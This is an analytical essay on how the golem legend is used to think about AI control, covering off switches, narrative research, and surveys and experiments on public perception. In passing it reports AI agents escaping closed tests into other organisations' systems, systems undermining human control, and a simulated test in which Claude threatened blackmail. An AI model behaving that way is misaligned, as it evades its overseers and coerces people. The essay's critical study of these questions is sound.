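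Another reader noted that the genie appears in only a tiny part of the paper and is used with only one moral theory, hedonistic utilitarianism, before the discussion moves on to machines. This reader advised either keeping the genie until every theory had been covered or leaving it out. In the later version of the chapter, the genie still disappears after its own short section. A third reader complained that the draft did not explain what sort of creature the genie was. People know genies as tricksters, and a reader who pictures an evil one will blame the disaster on malice, when the genie is supposed to ruin the universe without any ill will.

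These few readers already followed the subject closely, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a newcomer would take the story. But the text supports the second reader's point. The argument would lose nothing without the golem, because the power and finality come from the genie. The golem, which the chapter borrows from Pratchett, does nothing worse than polish a dish until it is as thin as paper.

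The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had already made much the same argument in 1984 without a magical creature, in a passage that Muehlhauser and Helm quote in a footnote. He wrote that the more freedom we give a servant in choosing how to carry out our wishes, the more we expose ourselves to accidents. He added that our wishes are themselves ambiguous, so the difficulty is not just in wording them properly. His argument explains why the problem arises, which the story of the genie does not, but it is much easier to forget.

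### The same golem with opposite morals

People who know the golem story well draw different lessons about AI from it, which suggests that it contains no definite one. According to *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, in The New Atlantis, Jewish authors over the centuries hardly agreed on how to make a golem, what it could do or what its status was beside human beings, so later writers have many versions to choose from.

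Writings that compare AI to the golem differ on whether good instructions would be enough. A 2023 essay in Sapir, a journal of Jewish ideas, describes the mystical Book of Creation as having become a kind of programmer's manual, in which proper programming and instruction produce a good golem, which suggests that careful makers can get it right. The Golem Genie suggests that no instruction anyone has yet thought of would be good enough. The Atlanta Jewish Times' *Is Artificial Intelligence the New ‘Golem’?* falls somewhere between them. It treats a golem without common sense as an example of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and asks whether we could correct such systems in time or turn them off as Rabbi Loew did.

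People disagree even more sharply about the off switch. Rabbi Byron Sherwin, whose *Golems Among Us* (2004) applies the legend to biotechnology, sees the golem as a symbol of the righteous use of human skill and Frankenstein's monster as a symbol of vanity and exploitation. In his telling, Rabbi Loew feeds, clothes and houses the golem, and puts it to rest when the community no longer needs it. The bioethicist Paul Wolpe made a similar argument in 2010 to a US presidential commission studying synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. He said Frankenstein's monster has no safety mechanism, whereas the golem "always remains under control of its creator", who can erase a letter from its forehead. He was glad that leading synthetic biologists had taken the idea of a safety valve seriously.

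Wolpe's description is not quite consistent, because he also says that the rabbi uses the safety valve when the golem gets out of control. He evidently means that the rabbi can always regain control. That is true of the Prague legend, but in the story of Rabbi Eliyahu the safety valve works and the falling golem crushes the man who used it. Sherwin's grasp of modern science has its critics too. *Letting Loose the Golem on Society's Dilemmas*, the Forward's review of his book, complains that outside Jewish law and mysticism he relies almost entirely on secondary sources and too readily believes biotechnology experts.

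In a Washington Examiner piece taken from his book, the lawyer Michael Rosen applies the reassuring version of the legend to AI. Because a golem's maker was able and willing to end its existence, Rosen recommends some sort of kill switch for AI. He also recommends voluntary guidelines for AI companies instead of regulations that would "unduly shackle the golem". Nothing in the legend supports voluntary guidelines over laws, and a reader could as easily conclude that the government should inspect AI companies. The Civitas Institute, reviewing the same book, finds a different lesson in the religious tradition, that people must not treat persons as objects or objects as persons.

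Wiener, who called the machine a modern golem, had rejected the safety-valve argument decades earlier. He wrote that a failsafe device is useful against a danger its designers already understand, such as a pump that might explode under pressure, but of little value against a danger nobody has recognised, because nobody knows which failure to prepare for. He therefore thought such devices might be necessary but could not be sufficient. His objection comes from engineering, not the tale, and it is a good one, because a switch protects people only if they notice the trouble in time to use it.

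Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin focused on a different feature of the golem, the way inanimate matter suddenly gains abilities nobody put into it, in a 2023 talk presented as a podcast in the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023). They called the new generative large language multimodal models, which handle text, images and sound together, "Gollem-class AIs", a name based on the initials. They were worried about companies racing to release products before anyone understood them. They said explicitly that they did not mean machines with minds and goals of their own, and that they were not discussing a takeover by a superhuman AI.

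The folklore is a poor fit for this. Arnold's golem grows bigger and stronger every day but doesn't pick up new skills, and the golem is best known for being unable to speak. The talk's main argument doesn't depend on the golem, and golem stories can't settle whether it is right. Harris and Raskin compare AI with social media, where companies competed for attention and did harm that none of them had intended. They reason that a technology which confers power starts a race that will end in tragedy unless the competitors coordinate.

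Commentary from late 2026 is just as varied. Moskovitz (2026), in the blog post *AI and Religion: Mind Your Golems*, uses the golem to assign blame. If an autonomous weapon running on the AI model Grok kills someone, he holds Elon Musk and his shareholders responsible. If ChatGPT advises a teenager to take her own life, he blames Sam Altman, OpenAI and its employees. He says people who train or prompt a network of agents to rob a bank by hacking share the guilt too. The idea that makers are responsible for what they make fits the legend, but the legend has only one maker, so Moskovitz has to go beyond it to blame shareholders, employees and users. The Jewish Journal's *The Real Danger of AI* spreads the blame wider still, concluding that the problem is us rather than the golem. It expresses doubt that machines will take over the world but warns that they will impoverish human life, because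 students already read summaries instead of books.

The Czech commentator Pehe (2026) argues against taking reassurance from the golem legends. His title, *Moderní technologie se stále více vymykají kontrole. Nikdo k nim nemá šém*, means "Modern technologies are slipping further out of control. Nobody has the shem for them". The shem is the object bearing God's name that brings the golem to life. In a Czech film, it is a ball that fits into the golem's forehead, and whoever inserts it commands the golem. A baker ends up using the golem's enormous energy to run his bakery for ordinary people. Pehe observes that all the legends end with someone taming the golem. He doubts that anyone will tame AI, since the American president has said that the United States cannot regulate it without losing a race to China.

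As evidence, Pehe cites experiments in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents got out of supposedly closed tests and into other organisations' systems. These are relevant to his claim and to the idea that a box will hold a superintelligent machine. But he also cites the collapse of American air traffic, with more than eleven thousand cancelled flights, which reportedly began when technicians tried to replace an outdated router at a small airport in Arkansas. A router is not a servant that can obey or disobey. If a failed router counts as a golem, then so does any complicated system that breaks down, and we can no longer learn anything specific about AI from the comparison.

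### Knowing how the story ends

People who retell the golem legend know how it ends, so they can look back, see which of the rabbi's decisions mattered, and present the forgotten Sabbath as the mistake. Nobody knows how the development of AI will end. A writer who says that we are like Rabbi Loew therefore has to choose an ending, and that choice is already a forecast. Wolpe and Rosen choose the version in which the rabbi reaches the golem in time, and they recommend safety valves. Pehe says that this time there is no shem, and he despairs of control. Each of them already held the belief about AI that he seems to take from the story.

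The historian Jörn Rüsen has described several ways of using stories about the past, including the exemplary and the genetic. In the exemplary use, a past event illustrates a rule that holds at all times. The genetic use emphasizes change, so an old lesson may no longer apply because circumstances are different. Most writers who compare AI with the golem use the story in the exemplary way, to support a rule such as "creations escape their creators." Such a rule needs evidence from outside the story, since many creations never escape. Scholem's speech was partly genetic, because he asked what was new about the new golem. His answer, that it could learn, is more useful than the resemblance between letters and binary digits.

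### Evidence, illustration or hypothesis

Some writers treat the legend as evidence. Aish's *Stephen Hawking and the Golem* presents the legend as carrying a subliminal message "for centuries", that the ability to create differs from the power to control. Even if the dates supported this, the message would not be evidence about AI, because nobody who told the story had observed an AI system. If the Prague golem had behaved perfectly in every version, nobody would have a reason to think AI any safer.

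Wiener offers the best defence of such legends when he calls them "the accumulated common sense of humanity". People have given orders to servants, soldiers and apprentices for thousands of years, and the tales may preserve what they learned about how orders go wrong. This is probably partly right. But a servant who does exactly what his master had in mind makes a dull story, so folklore would be full of disastrous orders even if nearly all orders turned out well. We therefore cannot use the tales to estimate how often such failures happen, although they are good evidence that they can.

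The golem is more useful as an illustration, provided the teller picks the right story and explains where the comparison fails. The flooded kitchen illustrates a badly specified goal very well, but it illustrates the control problem poorly because the rabbi comes home and stops the golem at once. The Golem Genie has the opposite defect because it allows no correction. A listener who hears only one of these stories may become too calm or too frightened about whether people can intervene, though neither story is evidence about that.

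I think the golem legend is most useful as a source of hypotheses, provided that someone then tests them on real systems. The kitchen tale suggests checking whether an AI agent will stop when the person asking is not the one in charge. The story of Eliyahu's golem suggests checking whether a way of stopping a system still works after the system has become more capable, and whether using it late does damage of its own. Scholem's speech suggests asking whether a system's ability to learn makes its mistakes easier or harder to correct. Any of these tests could come out in AI's favour, and the evidence would be the test results rather than the legend. Hypotheses drawn from the legend would also miss some risks. The race that Pehe and *The AI Dilemma* both warn about has no counterpart in it, because Rabbi Loew has no rival building a golem of his own.

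## The scholarly case that inherited stories mislead

The missing rival rabbi is one example of a broader complaint from scholars of literature, film and science communication. They work in AI narratives research, which studies how fiction and non-fiction portray intelligent machines and what effects those portrayals have. Many of them argue that English-speaking audiences have inherited a few plots about artificial servants and rebels, and that these plots lead people to hope for and fear the wrong things.

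### The Royal Society's workshops

*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) sets out the argument at length. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, produced the report with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge. It summarises discussions at four workshops they held between May 2017 and May 2018 with more than 150 experts, including AI researchers, historians, anthropologists, journalists and politicians. It is not presented as a systematic review, and it covers only the English-speaking West, mostly Britain.

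The participants noticed that storytellers usually give intelligent machines human bodies. They do so because people take themselves as the model of an intelligent being and imagine machines doing human jobs, and because film-makers need something for an actor to play. In one exception, E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people depend on a vast machine with no single body, and worship it until it fails. British news media often illustrate articles about AI safety with the Terminator, the humanoid killer robot from the film series.

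Popular stories also go to extremes, with AI either ending disease and drudgery or enslaving everyone. According to the report, this is partly because studios see films that resemble past successes as safer financially, and partly because a story about a world where nothing goes wrong is dull. Whether a machine seems wonderful or terrible depends a good deal on who controls it. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, discussed at one workshop, found that control and its loss recur often in films about AI.

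The participants worried mainly that these stories have little to do with real systems. People who expect a utopia may lose confidence in AI when it disappoints them. People who expect killer robots may overlook the biased decisions and loss of privacy that AI already causes. Politicians may then regulate the wrong thing, and funders may favour the research that most resembles the films.

Only part of this argument has held up. A humanlike body was a poor guide to AI in 2018 and still is, since the systems that most worry safety researchers are programs. But the report also described much of what is in the stories as "decades if not centuries away". The AI agents' escapes from closed tests in 2026 would have surprised someone who relied on the experts' timetable more than someone who had learned from old stories that machines escape their makers' control.

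The project also aimed to build public confidence in AI, as well as to improve accuracy. The Royal Society's press release for the report, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), calls for more varied portrayals of AI "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". A story can reduce public confidence and still be right, so evidence that it makes people wary of AI does not show that it misleads them. Some participants in the workshop on earlier technologies said that fear of nuclear power had been partly helpful, because it led the people working on it to make safety part of their culture. But that fear drew on bombs that had already destroyed two cities, and no comparable event supports fear of a golem.

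The report's short history of imagined machines runs from the golden attendants in Homer's *Iliad* to Frankenstein's monster and the television series *Westworld*, but it omits the golem. Critics who apply the report's findings to the golem therefore assume that it resembles these better-known examples. It differs from them in at least one way. The report criticises what it calls "narrative injustice", in which a few privileged groups write most of the influential AI stories and supply most of their heroes. A legend about a persecuted Jewish community that makes its own protector is closer to the stories the report calls for than to the ones it criticises.

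### Four hopes and four fears

Two members of the project team, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, sorted the stories more systematically. Their 2019 paper, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works. The works they cite range from an ancient Greek epic to a PwC publication on robots in health care. They describe four hopes, each with a parallel fear, and argue that control links each hope to its fear. For example, a man whose robots do all his work enjoys a life of ease as long as he decides what they do. If he loses that control, he may find that nobody needs him.

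| Hope | Parallel fear | In the best-known golem tales |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | Neither |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | The hope, when the golem does housework |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other | Neither |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us | The hope, when the golem guards the ghetto, and the fear, when it rampages |

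The golem does not fit within one pair of hope and fear. Weisel's golem does the chores, which matches the hope for ease, but people come to fear its frenzy rather than the loss of their jobs. Rosenberg's golem gives a threatened community power over its attackers, a defensive kind of dominance, and the popular version then adds the uprising. Even "uprising" describes some older tales poorly, since the golem that crushed Rabbi Eliyahu was bending down on his orders.

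None of the four fears quite covers the golem that floods the kitchen by doing just what the rabbi's wife said. In a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, Dihal explains that imagined machines are so unpredictable because the humanlike qualities they would need to fulfil our hopes also give them the autonomy to choose not to. This explains robots that rebel, but not the golem, which obeys. The golem is most useful to people thinking about AI as an example of the specification problem, which is easy to miss in a scheme whose fourth fear is of machines that turn against us.

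Cave and Dihal argue that these perceptions can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate AI, even when they have little to do with the technology. Hermann (2020), in *Beware of fictional AI narratives*, replied that fiction is metaphor and misleads only when people read it as a forecast. Her point works well for *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot", which comes from a word for forced labour. From the play, an audience can learn something about exploited workers without expecting a war with machines. Her point works less well for the golem, because many people who bring the golem into discussions of AI mean it as a forecast. For example, when Pehe writes that nobody has the shem for modern technology, he is predicting that people will not regain control.

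*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), published in *SFRA Review*, a journal of science fiction research, defends the forecasts themselves. It grants that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful applications of AI, but argues that fiction also lets the public reason about such scenarios, so that people can dismiss unfounded fears and consider ones that at first seem far-fetched. For this to work, readers need some way to tell the two apart, and a good plot doesn't provide one, because a novelist can make any takeover convincing by having each safeguard fail at the right moment.

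### Artificial slaves

Critics also argue that the golem myth, as a story about a perfect servant, makes domination look normal and any independence in the servant look like revolt.

Kevin LaGrandeur, who studies technology and culture, traces the first half of this charge to ancient Greece. *Artificial Slaves, and Their Relevance Today* (LaGrandeur, 2013) summarises his book on artificial servants in the literature of Shakespeare's time and before. Aristotle imagined looms and musical instruments that would make life easier for the Greeks by understanding orders and working by themselves. In a play by Robert Greene, Friar Bacon tries to make a talking bronze head that will build a wall around all of England. LaGrandeur thinks such servants represent their makers' dreams of dominance over nature and, indirectly, over other people. The makers enjoy their new powers but find the servants hard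 to control, and risk becoming their servants.

*Ancient Definitions of Personhood and Difficult Social Precedents* (LaGrandeur, 2014) compares the golem with the homunculus, a tiny man that alchemists hoped to grow from semen. Renaissance writers classed the homunculus with animals and automata, which they believed had no souls, so they could use it as a servant with a clear conscience. The golem's silence served a similar purpose. Many Kabbalists believed that speech was inseparable from reason, and Aristotle had taught that people who lacked reason were natural slaves. European writers of the sixteenth century used the same test to justify forcing American Indians into servitude.

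LaGrandeur also dates the servant golem to before the stories about Rabbi Eliyahu. The oldest known record of one, a manuscript from around the first half of the sixteenth century, describes a mute golem that belonged to Samuel the Pious, waited on him and accompanied him on long journeys through Germany and France.

A reader of the 2013 essay asked whether anyone in those centuries had worried that an intelligent machine would deserve its freedom. LaGrandeur replied that he had found little evidence of this, because most people already accepted that some intelligent beings were naturally subservient to others. His answer supports the claim that these stories fitted comfortably into societies that kept slaves. It also suggests that the belief in natural slavery came before the stories. Renaissance plays cannot show whether a golem story makes anyone today more comfortable with domination.

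The second half of the charge, about revolt, comes from Beth Singler, another member of the Royal Society's project team. Singler (2018), in *AI slaves*, counts the golem among the ancestors of a master-and-slave story that dominates popular accounts of AI. She quotes an American advertisement from the 1950s that promised "by 1965, slavery will be back", in the form of robots. She argues that such promises create fear because people think a being with a mind cannot be content as a slave, so when companies say they are building minds that will serve us, audiences expect those minds to want freedom.

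If Singler is right, the servant story could distort people's judgement of AI by leading them to equate obedience with safety. Someone who does so will wrongly fault a chatbot for refusing to help a user poison someone, and wrongly trust a system that carries out a foolish order without complaint, which is the kind of servant Wiener warned about. The golem tradition offers a corrective in the medieval tale where the golem speaks, disagrees with its makers and gives them good advice, but writers on AI more often choose the silent servant of Prague.

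The computer scientist Joanna Bryson titled a paper "Robots Should Be Slaves", and many people thought she meant that robots could be human and that we should treat them badly anyway. In *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, she says she regrets the title because nothing can break the idea that slaves are humans somebody owns. One author's experience is slim evidence, but it concerns how readers reacted, which LaGrandeur's sources cannot show.

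### Whether the fear comes from human nature

The psychologist Iris Berent argues in *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) that our fear of robots comes from the way human minds work, so perhaps the stories do not cause it at all. We would be astonished if a ball started rolling by itself, but nobody is surprised when a person gets up from the couch. We explain the movements of objects by physics and those of people by what they think and want. Deep down, Berent says, we believe mind and matter are entirely distinct, so a thing made of clay or silicon that seems to think disturbs us. Instead of accepting that matter can think, we credit the thing with an immaterial mind, then project our fear onto it and see it as rebellious.

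One of her main examples is the golem, which she says "predictably" rebelled in a story hundreds of years older than *Frankenstein*. The history of the legend doesn't support this. The earliest known story of the golem's rampage in Prague is later than *Frankenstein* (1818), and Eliyahu's older golem did not rebel. For more than a thousand years before Eliyahu, Jews told stories about artificial men who threatened nobody. Those stories are hard to explain if people reliably imagine living clay as a menace.

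Japan also fits her theory poorly. The Royal Society's report says that Japanese fiction shows AI more often as a friend or tool than as a slave or servant, and that the most familiar intelligent machine there is Doraemon, a robot cat. This suggests that culture matters a good deal, although stories don't reliably show what their audiences fear.

Berent accepts that none of this proves a robot rebellion impossible, but she calls such scenarios improbable, partly because Siri listed McDonald's locations when people asked for restaurants other than McDonald's. That was a reasonable point about Siri in 2020, but it is no guide to the AI of 2026. The origin of a fear also doesn't determine whether it is justified. A passenger may be afraid of flying because she once saw a film about a crash, and her plane may still have a faulty engine.

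### The stories that experts miss

If the familiar stories mislead, one remedy is to tell different ones. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars from fields such as computing, literature, education and AI ethics. The interviews, held online in the summer of 2020, covered which stories about AI dominate and which are missing. The scholars thought the dominant stories presented AI as either a threat or a cure-all, and they blamed the media, science fiction writers and big technology companies. One expected the future to be "more like Google than like The Terminator".

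More than half of the scholars wanted stories about AI in art and other creative work. They also mentioned teaching, health care and the environment. One pointed out that AI does much of its work in factories, farms and postal sorting, which storytellers and the public rarely see. These might be "boring stories", but they would show how AI becomes part of the way a society runs. Another described how facial recognition could increase policing of the communities that police already stop and search the most. A scholar with very poor eyesight looked forward to self-driving cars, but their partner hated the idea, so even a positive story about AI will not appeal to everyone.

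The more realistic stories that these scholars ask for would help someone who can picture AI only as a monster, but would not help them judge whether people could lose control of a much more capable system. Most of the scholars did not take that possibility very seriously. One thought human-level AI was a question for science fiction, not a realistic prospect. Another called the idea that AI could substitute for humans "absolute nonsense". Given how well some language models now do in virology, experts who ask for more realistic stories can also be wrong about what is realistic.

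One of the scientists had a different view of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL turns against the astronauts aboard its spaceship. The scientist said that the system had ranked the outcome of the mission above the lives of the crew, and called this "an error of specification". The film, which other interviewees cited as a source of misplaced fear, therefore also contains a clear example of the specification problem. A scientist might notice this while most viewers remember only a sinister machine, but the researchers did not interview ordinary viewers. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what experts believe about the stories, not the stories themselves, and they recommend interviewing the public as well.

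### Policy and marketing

More recent work looks for the same patterns in manifestos, news and advertising. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts about AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Muehlhauser and Helm had worked, warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity and calls for an international effort to halt or strictly regulate its development. The investor Marc Andreessen wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants technology to serve marginalised communities and defends people's right to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each camp treats the course of AI as predetermined, which leaves governments few options. The first camp sees centralised control as the only solution, the second rejects regulation, and some members of the third think reform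 is futile.

One text per camp is not much evidence, and two of the texts fit the argument poorly. Anyone who campaigns for a halt must think people can still change the course of AI, and DAIR says outright that people may reject it. The paper does show a drawback of inherited stories that the Royal Society's report does not dwell on. Andreessen dismisses his critics partly by associating their concerns with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. Someone who opens a warning about AI with the golem risks the same dismissal, since an impatient reader can write off the whole argument as folklore.

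Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, mostly examines how people in politics, business and the media talk about AI, rather than fiction. He objects to saying that AI systems "act" or "decide", and would rather call self-driving cars "automated" than "autonomous", because people set their goals and rules. In his view, talk of independent machines diverts attention from the organisations that build, buy and use them. A golem story can do the same if the teller dwells on the rampage and forgets the rabbi who made the golem. But it can also illustrate Rehak's point, as it does in Cwaik's column.

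Rehak's claim that AI systems cannot manipulate strategically is weaker, because the Singapore Consensus describes cases of systems that undermined human control. A company can be fully responsible for a system that also resists correction, just as a dog's owner is responsible for its bites.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the problem to the term "artificial intelligence", which she describes as marketing from the beginning. John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label for a grant proposal that would tie together several different problems, appeal to a funder and set their work apart from Wiener's cybernetics. She argues that scientists and technologists who speak earnestly of thinking machines today take advantage of their audience's familiarity with science fiction. If so, companies may benefit from frightening stories as well as flattering ones,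 since both make a product sound powerful.

Bender also argues that the label makes many separate, purpose-built systems look like one flexible mind. The point fits a chess program and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but it doesn't fit current language models well, because a single model can translate a letter, write software and discuss a photograph.

### What audiences actually take away

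Nearly all of this research examines what stories contain or what experts think of them. To show that the stories mislead people, scholars also need to know what audiences come to believe. The Royal Society's report states that narratives "have real world effects", yet its list of future research includes much of the work that would show this, such as a large survey of how science fiction influences AI researchers and studies comparing media coverage with public perception and policy. Musa Giuliano (2020), in *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer, with examples of how analogies from myth and fairy tale have guided outside commentators' readings of AI, though commentators are unusual readers because they write down what they think.

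An audience may ignore a story, forget it or draw the opposite lesson. Sherwin and Pehe know the same legend, but it reassures one of them and alarms the other. Scholars also disagree about the golem. Apprich, introducing a book on the history of intelligent machinery, puts the golem at its centre because it wanders between life and death, and between what we consider intelligent and what we do not. A critic could say that this ambiguity encourages people to see a mind in a machine that has none. Both readings are plausible, and finding out which effect the story has requires studying the people who hear it. *Scary Robots*, a survey built on the four hopes and fears, asked the British public how far they shared them.

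## Surveys and experiments on what people expect of AI

When researchers ask people to compare AI with something, far more choose a tool or an assistant than anything that escapes control, although many also expect computers to become more powerful than humans. It is much harder to find out whether stories gave them these ideas. In experiments, reading a few pages about the dangers of AI can change some of a person's opinions in under an hour, but no one in the studies described here read a golem story.

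### What people compare AI with

Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan of the BBC surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom for *Scary Robots* (2019). They asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% wrote about computers doing things such as learning or making decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. Almost 8% expressed worry, although the question was not about feelings, and some wrote only "scary" or "creepy".

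The researchers then showed people eight sentences about the future, one for each hope and fear in Cave and Dihal's scheme. Forty-four per cent had already come across the "uprising" idea, 30% thought it likely to come true, and only 16% thought it unlikely. The sentence they read was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which does not mention rebellion, so the result does not show that nearly a third of the British public expected machines to rebel. Those who agreed may have expected something like Arnold's golem, which grew stronger than the people of the house while still obeying them. The researchers did not ask whether a machine might first serve people faithfully and then escape their control, as the golem frame would lead people to expect.

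More people (55%) had heard that we might rely too much on machines and let them replace us in jobs, relationships and social life. More were also worried about this (51%) than about the uprising (45%), although the golem legends don't depict job loss.

Few respondents indicated where their ideas came from. Fourteen mentioned fiction, and every work they named was a film or television series, most often *AI: Artificial Intelligence*. Others may have been thinking of a film without saying so. British tabloids often print pictures of the Terminator, so the researchers were surprised that respondents with lower incomes and less education were less likely to know the uprising idea (39% against 47%). They recommended asking the public which stories had shaped their views. Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard were then doing a similar study of what AI researchers read.

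*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites two American polls. In one, 58% of respondents got information about AI from films, television and social media. In the other, from 2016, only 19% had not seen any of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. These figures don't show whether people believe the films. Kelley and colleagues also surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. The most common view was that AI could turn out well or badly depending on what happens, a sensible opinion rather than one of the extremes that critics of AI stories worry about.

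Since then, many people have used AI themselves. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about a thousand Americans a month, in twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, to complete the words "AI is like" with the best metaphor for how AI works. After discarding answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's, they had 11,790 metaphors. Software grouped these by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into twenty categories. The golem is not one of them, but several categories share something with it.

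| Category | Share of answers | Change over the period | What it shares with the golem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change | People make it for their own use |
| Assistant | 8% | More common | It serves and takes orders |
| Robot | 8% | More common | It often has a manufactured body |
| Genie, wizard or fortune-teller | 4% | No clear change | It has magical powers |
| Lifeform, such as a plant | 2% | No clear change | It may grow beyond control |
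| Figure from folklore | 1% | No clear change | It comes from an old tale |

Some features of the golem are common in Americans' ideas about AI, but nothing in the categories suggests that many people combine them into a servant that gets out of control. The genie category, with 498 answers, looks closest to Muehlhauser and Helm's Golem Genie, but according to the researchers, these people wrote mainly about how much a genie can do, not about wishes that go wrong. Only 78 people chose a figure from folklore, and one of them chose a fairy godmother who is "there to help you with whatever you need".

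Most of the answers were friendly. The researchers used software to score how warm and how competent each metaphor made AI sound, and "thief" was the only one of the twenty categories to come out cold on average. The scoring was crude, since it counted "It grinds my gears" as warm, but the changes over time are still interesting. Warmth rose by 41% and the share of humanlike metaphors by 34%, while competence fell by 8%. People increasingly compared AI to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend is more likely to believe its flattery than to run from it, so a monster story would be the wrong warning for them.

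The metaphor a person uses for AI is also a weak predictor of how far she trusts it. Age, gender, race, the date of the survey and how much people used AI explained 12% of the differences in trust. The twenty categories of metaphor explained another 3%, and the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness another 6%. The categories explained only an additional 2% of the differences in willingness to adopt AI. Cheng and colleagues warn that their data cannot show cause and effect. People may trust AI because they think of it as a friend, or call it a friend because it has been useful to them.

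The question may have missed some fears because it was about how AI works. A person who expects AI to take over the world could still sincerely answer that it works like a calculator. The last answers also date from August 2024, nearly two years before AI agents got out of closed tests in the summer of 2026.

### Human-sounding words and alarming facts

Critics such as Rehak and Bender expect humanlike descriptions of AI systems to mislead people. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues tested that expectation. Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans with no background in computer science and kept the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from three articles.

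The researchers randomly assigned some participants to read about language models and others to read about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon. Within each subject, half the readers got a version full of humanlike descriptions and half got the same content in plainer words. For example, people given the humanlike version read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while those given the plain version read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group, of 97 people, read articles about the dangers of AI, including catastrophic risks, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings when he left Google, and simulated tests in which the AI model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive.

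Hou and colleagues compared answers on thirteen measures, including who is to blame when AI does harm, whether AI will match doctors and teachers, and whether people might lose control of it. They used Bayes factors to compare how well the data fit two ideas, that a text changes people's answers and that it does not. A factor of 10 to 1 in favour of a change means the results are ten times as likely if the text has an effect as if it has none. A factor close to 1 to 1 means the results fit both ideas about equally well. They treated anything weaker than 3 to 1 as inconclusive. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can support the idea that a text has no effect.

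| Measure | Humanlike against plain wording | Before and after the text on dangers |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society | 8 to 1 for no difference | 147,324 to 1 for a change, to a worse view |
| Confidence in safety testing | 8 to 1 for no difference | 37 to 1 for a change, to less confidence |
| People losing control of AI | 7 to 1 for no difference | Inconclusive, 1.5 to 1 for no change |
| Developers' responsibility for harm | 6 to 1 for no difference | 3 to 1 for no change |
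| Whether AI will match human teachers | Inconclusive, 1.8 to 1 for no difference | Inconclusive, 1.8 to 1 for no change |

With both subjects combined, the evidence favoured "no difference" on twelve of the thirteen measures, all except the question about teachers. Readers of the humanlike texts did not blame developers noticeably less, or AI systems noticeably more, than readers of the plain ones, contrary to Rehak's worry about hidden responsibility.

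The study is better evidence against a large effect of wording than against a small one. Calculating a Bayes factor requires deciding beforehand how big an effect to expect if there is one, and Hou and colleagues chose about half a point on a five-point scale. When they repeated the analysis assuming an effect half that size, the number of measures with evidence of no difference fell from seven to two for the texts about language models, and from ten to three for those about recommendation systems. The researchers acknowledge that a small effect could still matter if millions of people read such descriptions every day.

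The text on dangers changed some opinions. The huge figure for AI's effect on society indicates very strong evidence of a change, not a huge change. The average answer moved by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, which is still a good deal for one sitting. In the other four groups, the average moved slightly the other way.

The result on loss of control was inconclusive even though the articles were largely about that danger, perhaps because the researchers used different statements before and after the reading to avoid repetition. One of the earlier statements, that AI systems can influence people's opinions and decisions, is much easier to accept than one of the later ones, that people may no longer be able to turn advanced AI systems off. Agreement therefore fell in all five groups, by about 0.7 points among people who had read about recommendation systems, 0.3 to 0.4 among those who had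 read about language models, and only 0.14 among those who had read about the dangers. This pattern suggests that the dangers text may have increased people's fear of losing control, and that the change in statements hid the increase. The published test cannot show whether this happened, because it compares the dangers group only with its own earlier answers.

The questions about safety testing changed in the same way, but their result still looks sound because confidence fell only among those who had read about the dangers and rose in the other four groups.

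People also described a picture of someone chatting with an AI system, once before the reading and once after. Those who had read about the dangers used more humanlike language the second time. The researchers call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor is about 2.7 to 1, which is inconclusive by their own rule.

A golem story describes what a servant did, why, and how somebody stopped it, so it is closer to the text on dangers than to a sentence in which a model "thinks". Hou and colleagues' results suggest that critics of the golem should worry more about the plot than about the golem's humanlike body. But the text on dangers was a set of factual articles, and readers may not take a legend as seriously.

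### Beasts and viruses

A metaphor may have more influence when it suggests what to do. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, with identical statistics. When asked for a solution, 74% of those who read about a beast proposed police, prisons or other enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest proposed looking for causes or improving things like schools and the economy. In a second experiment, the reports differed by only one word, and the gap was almost the same, at 71% against 54%.

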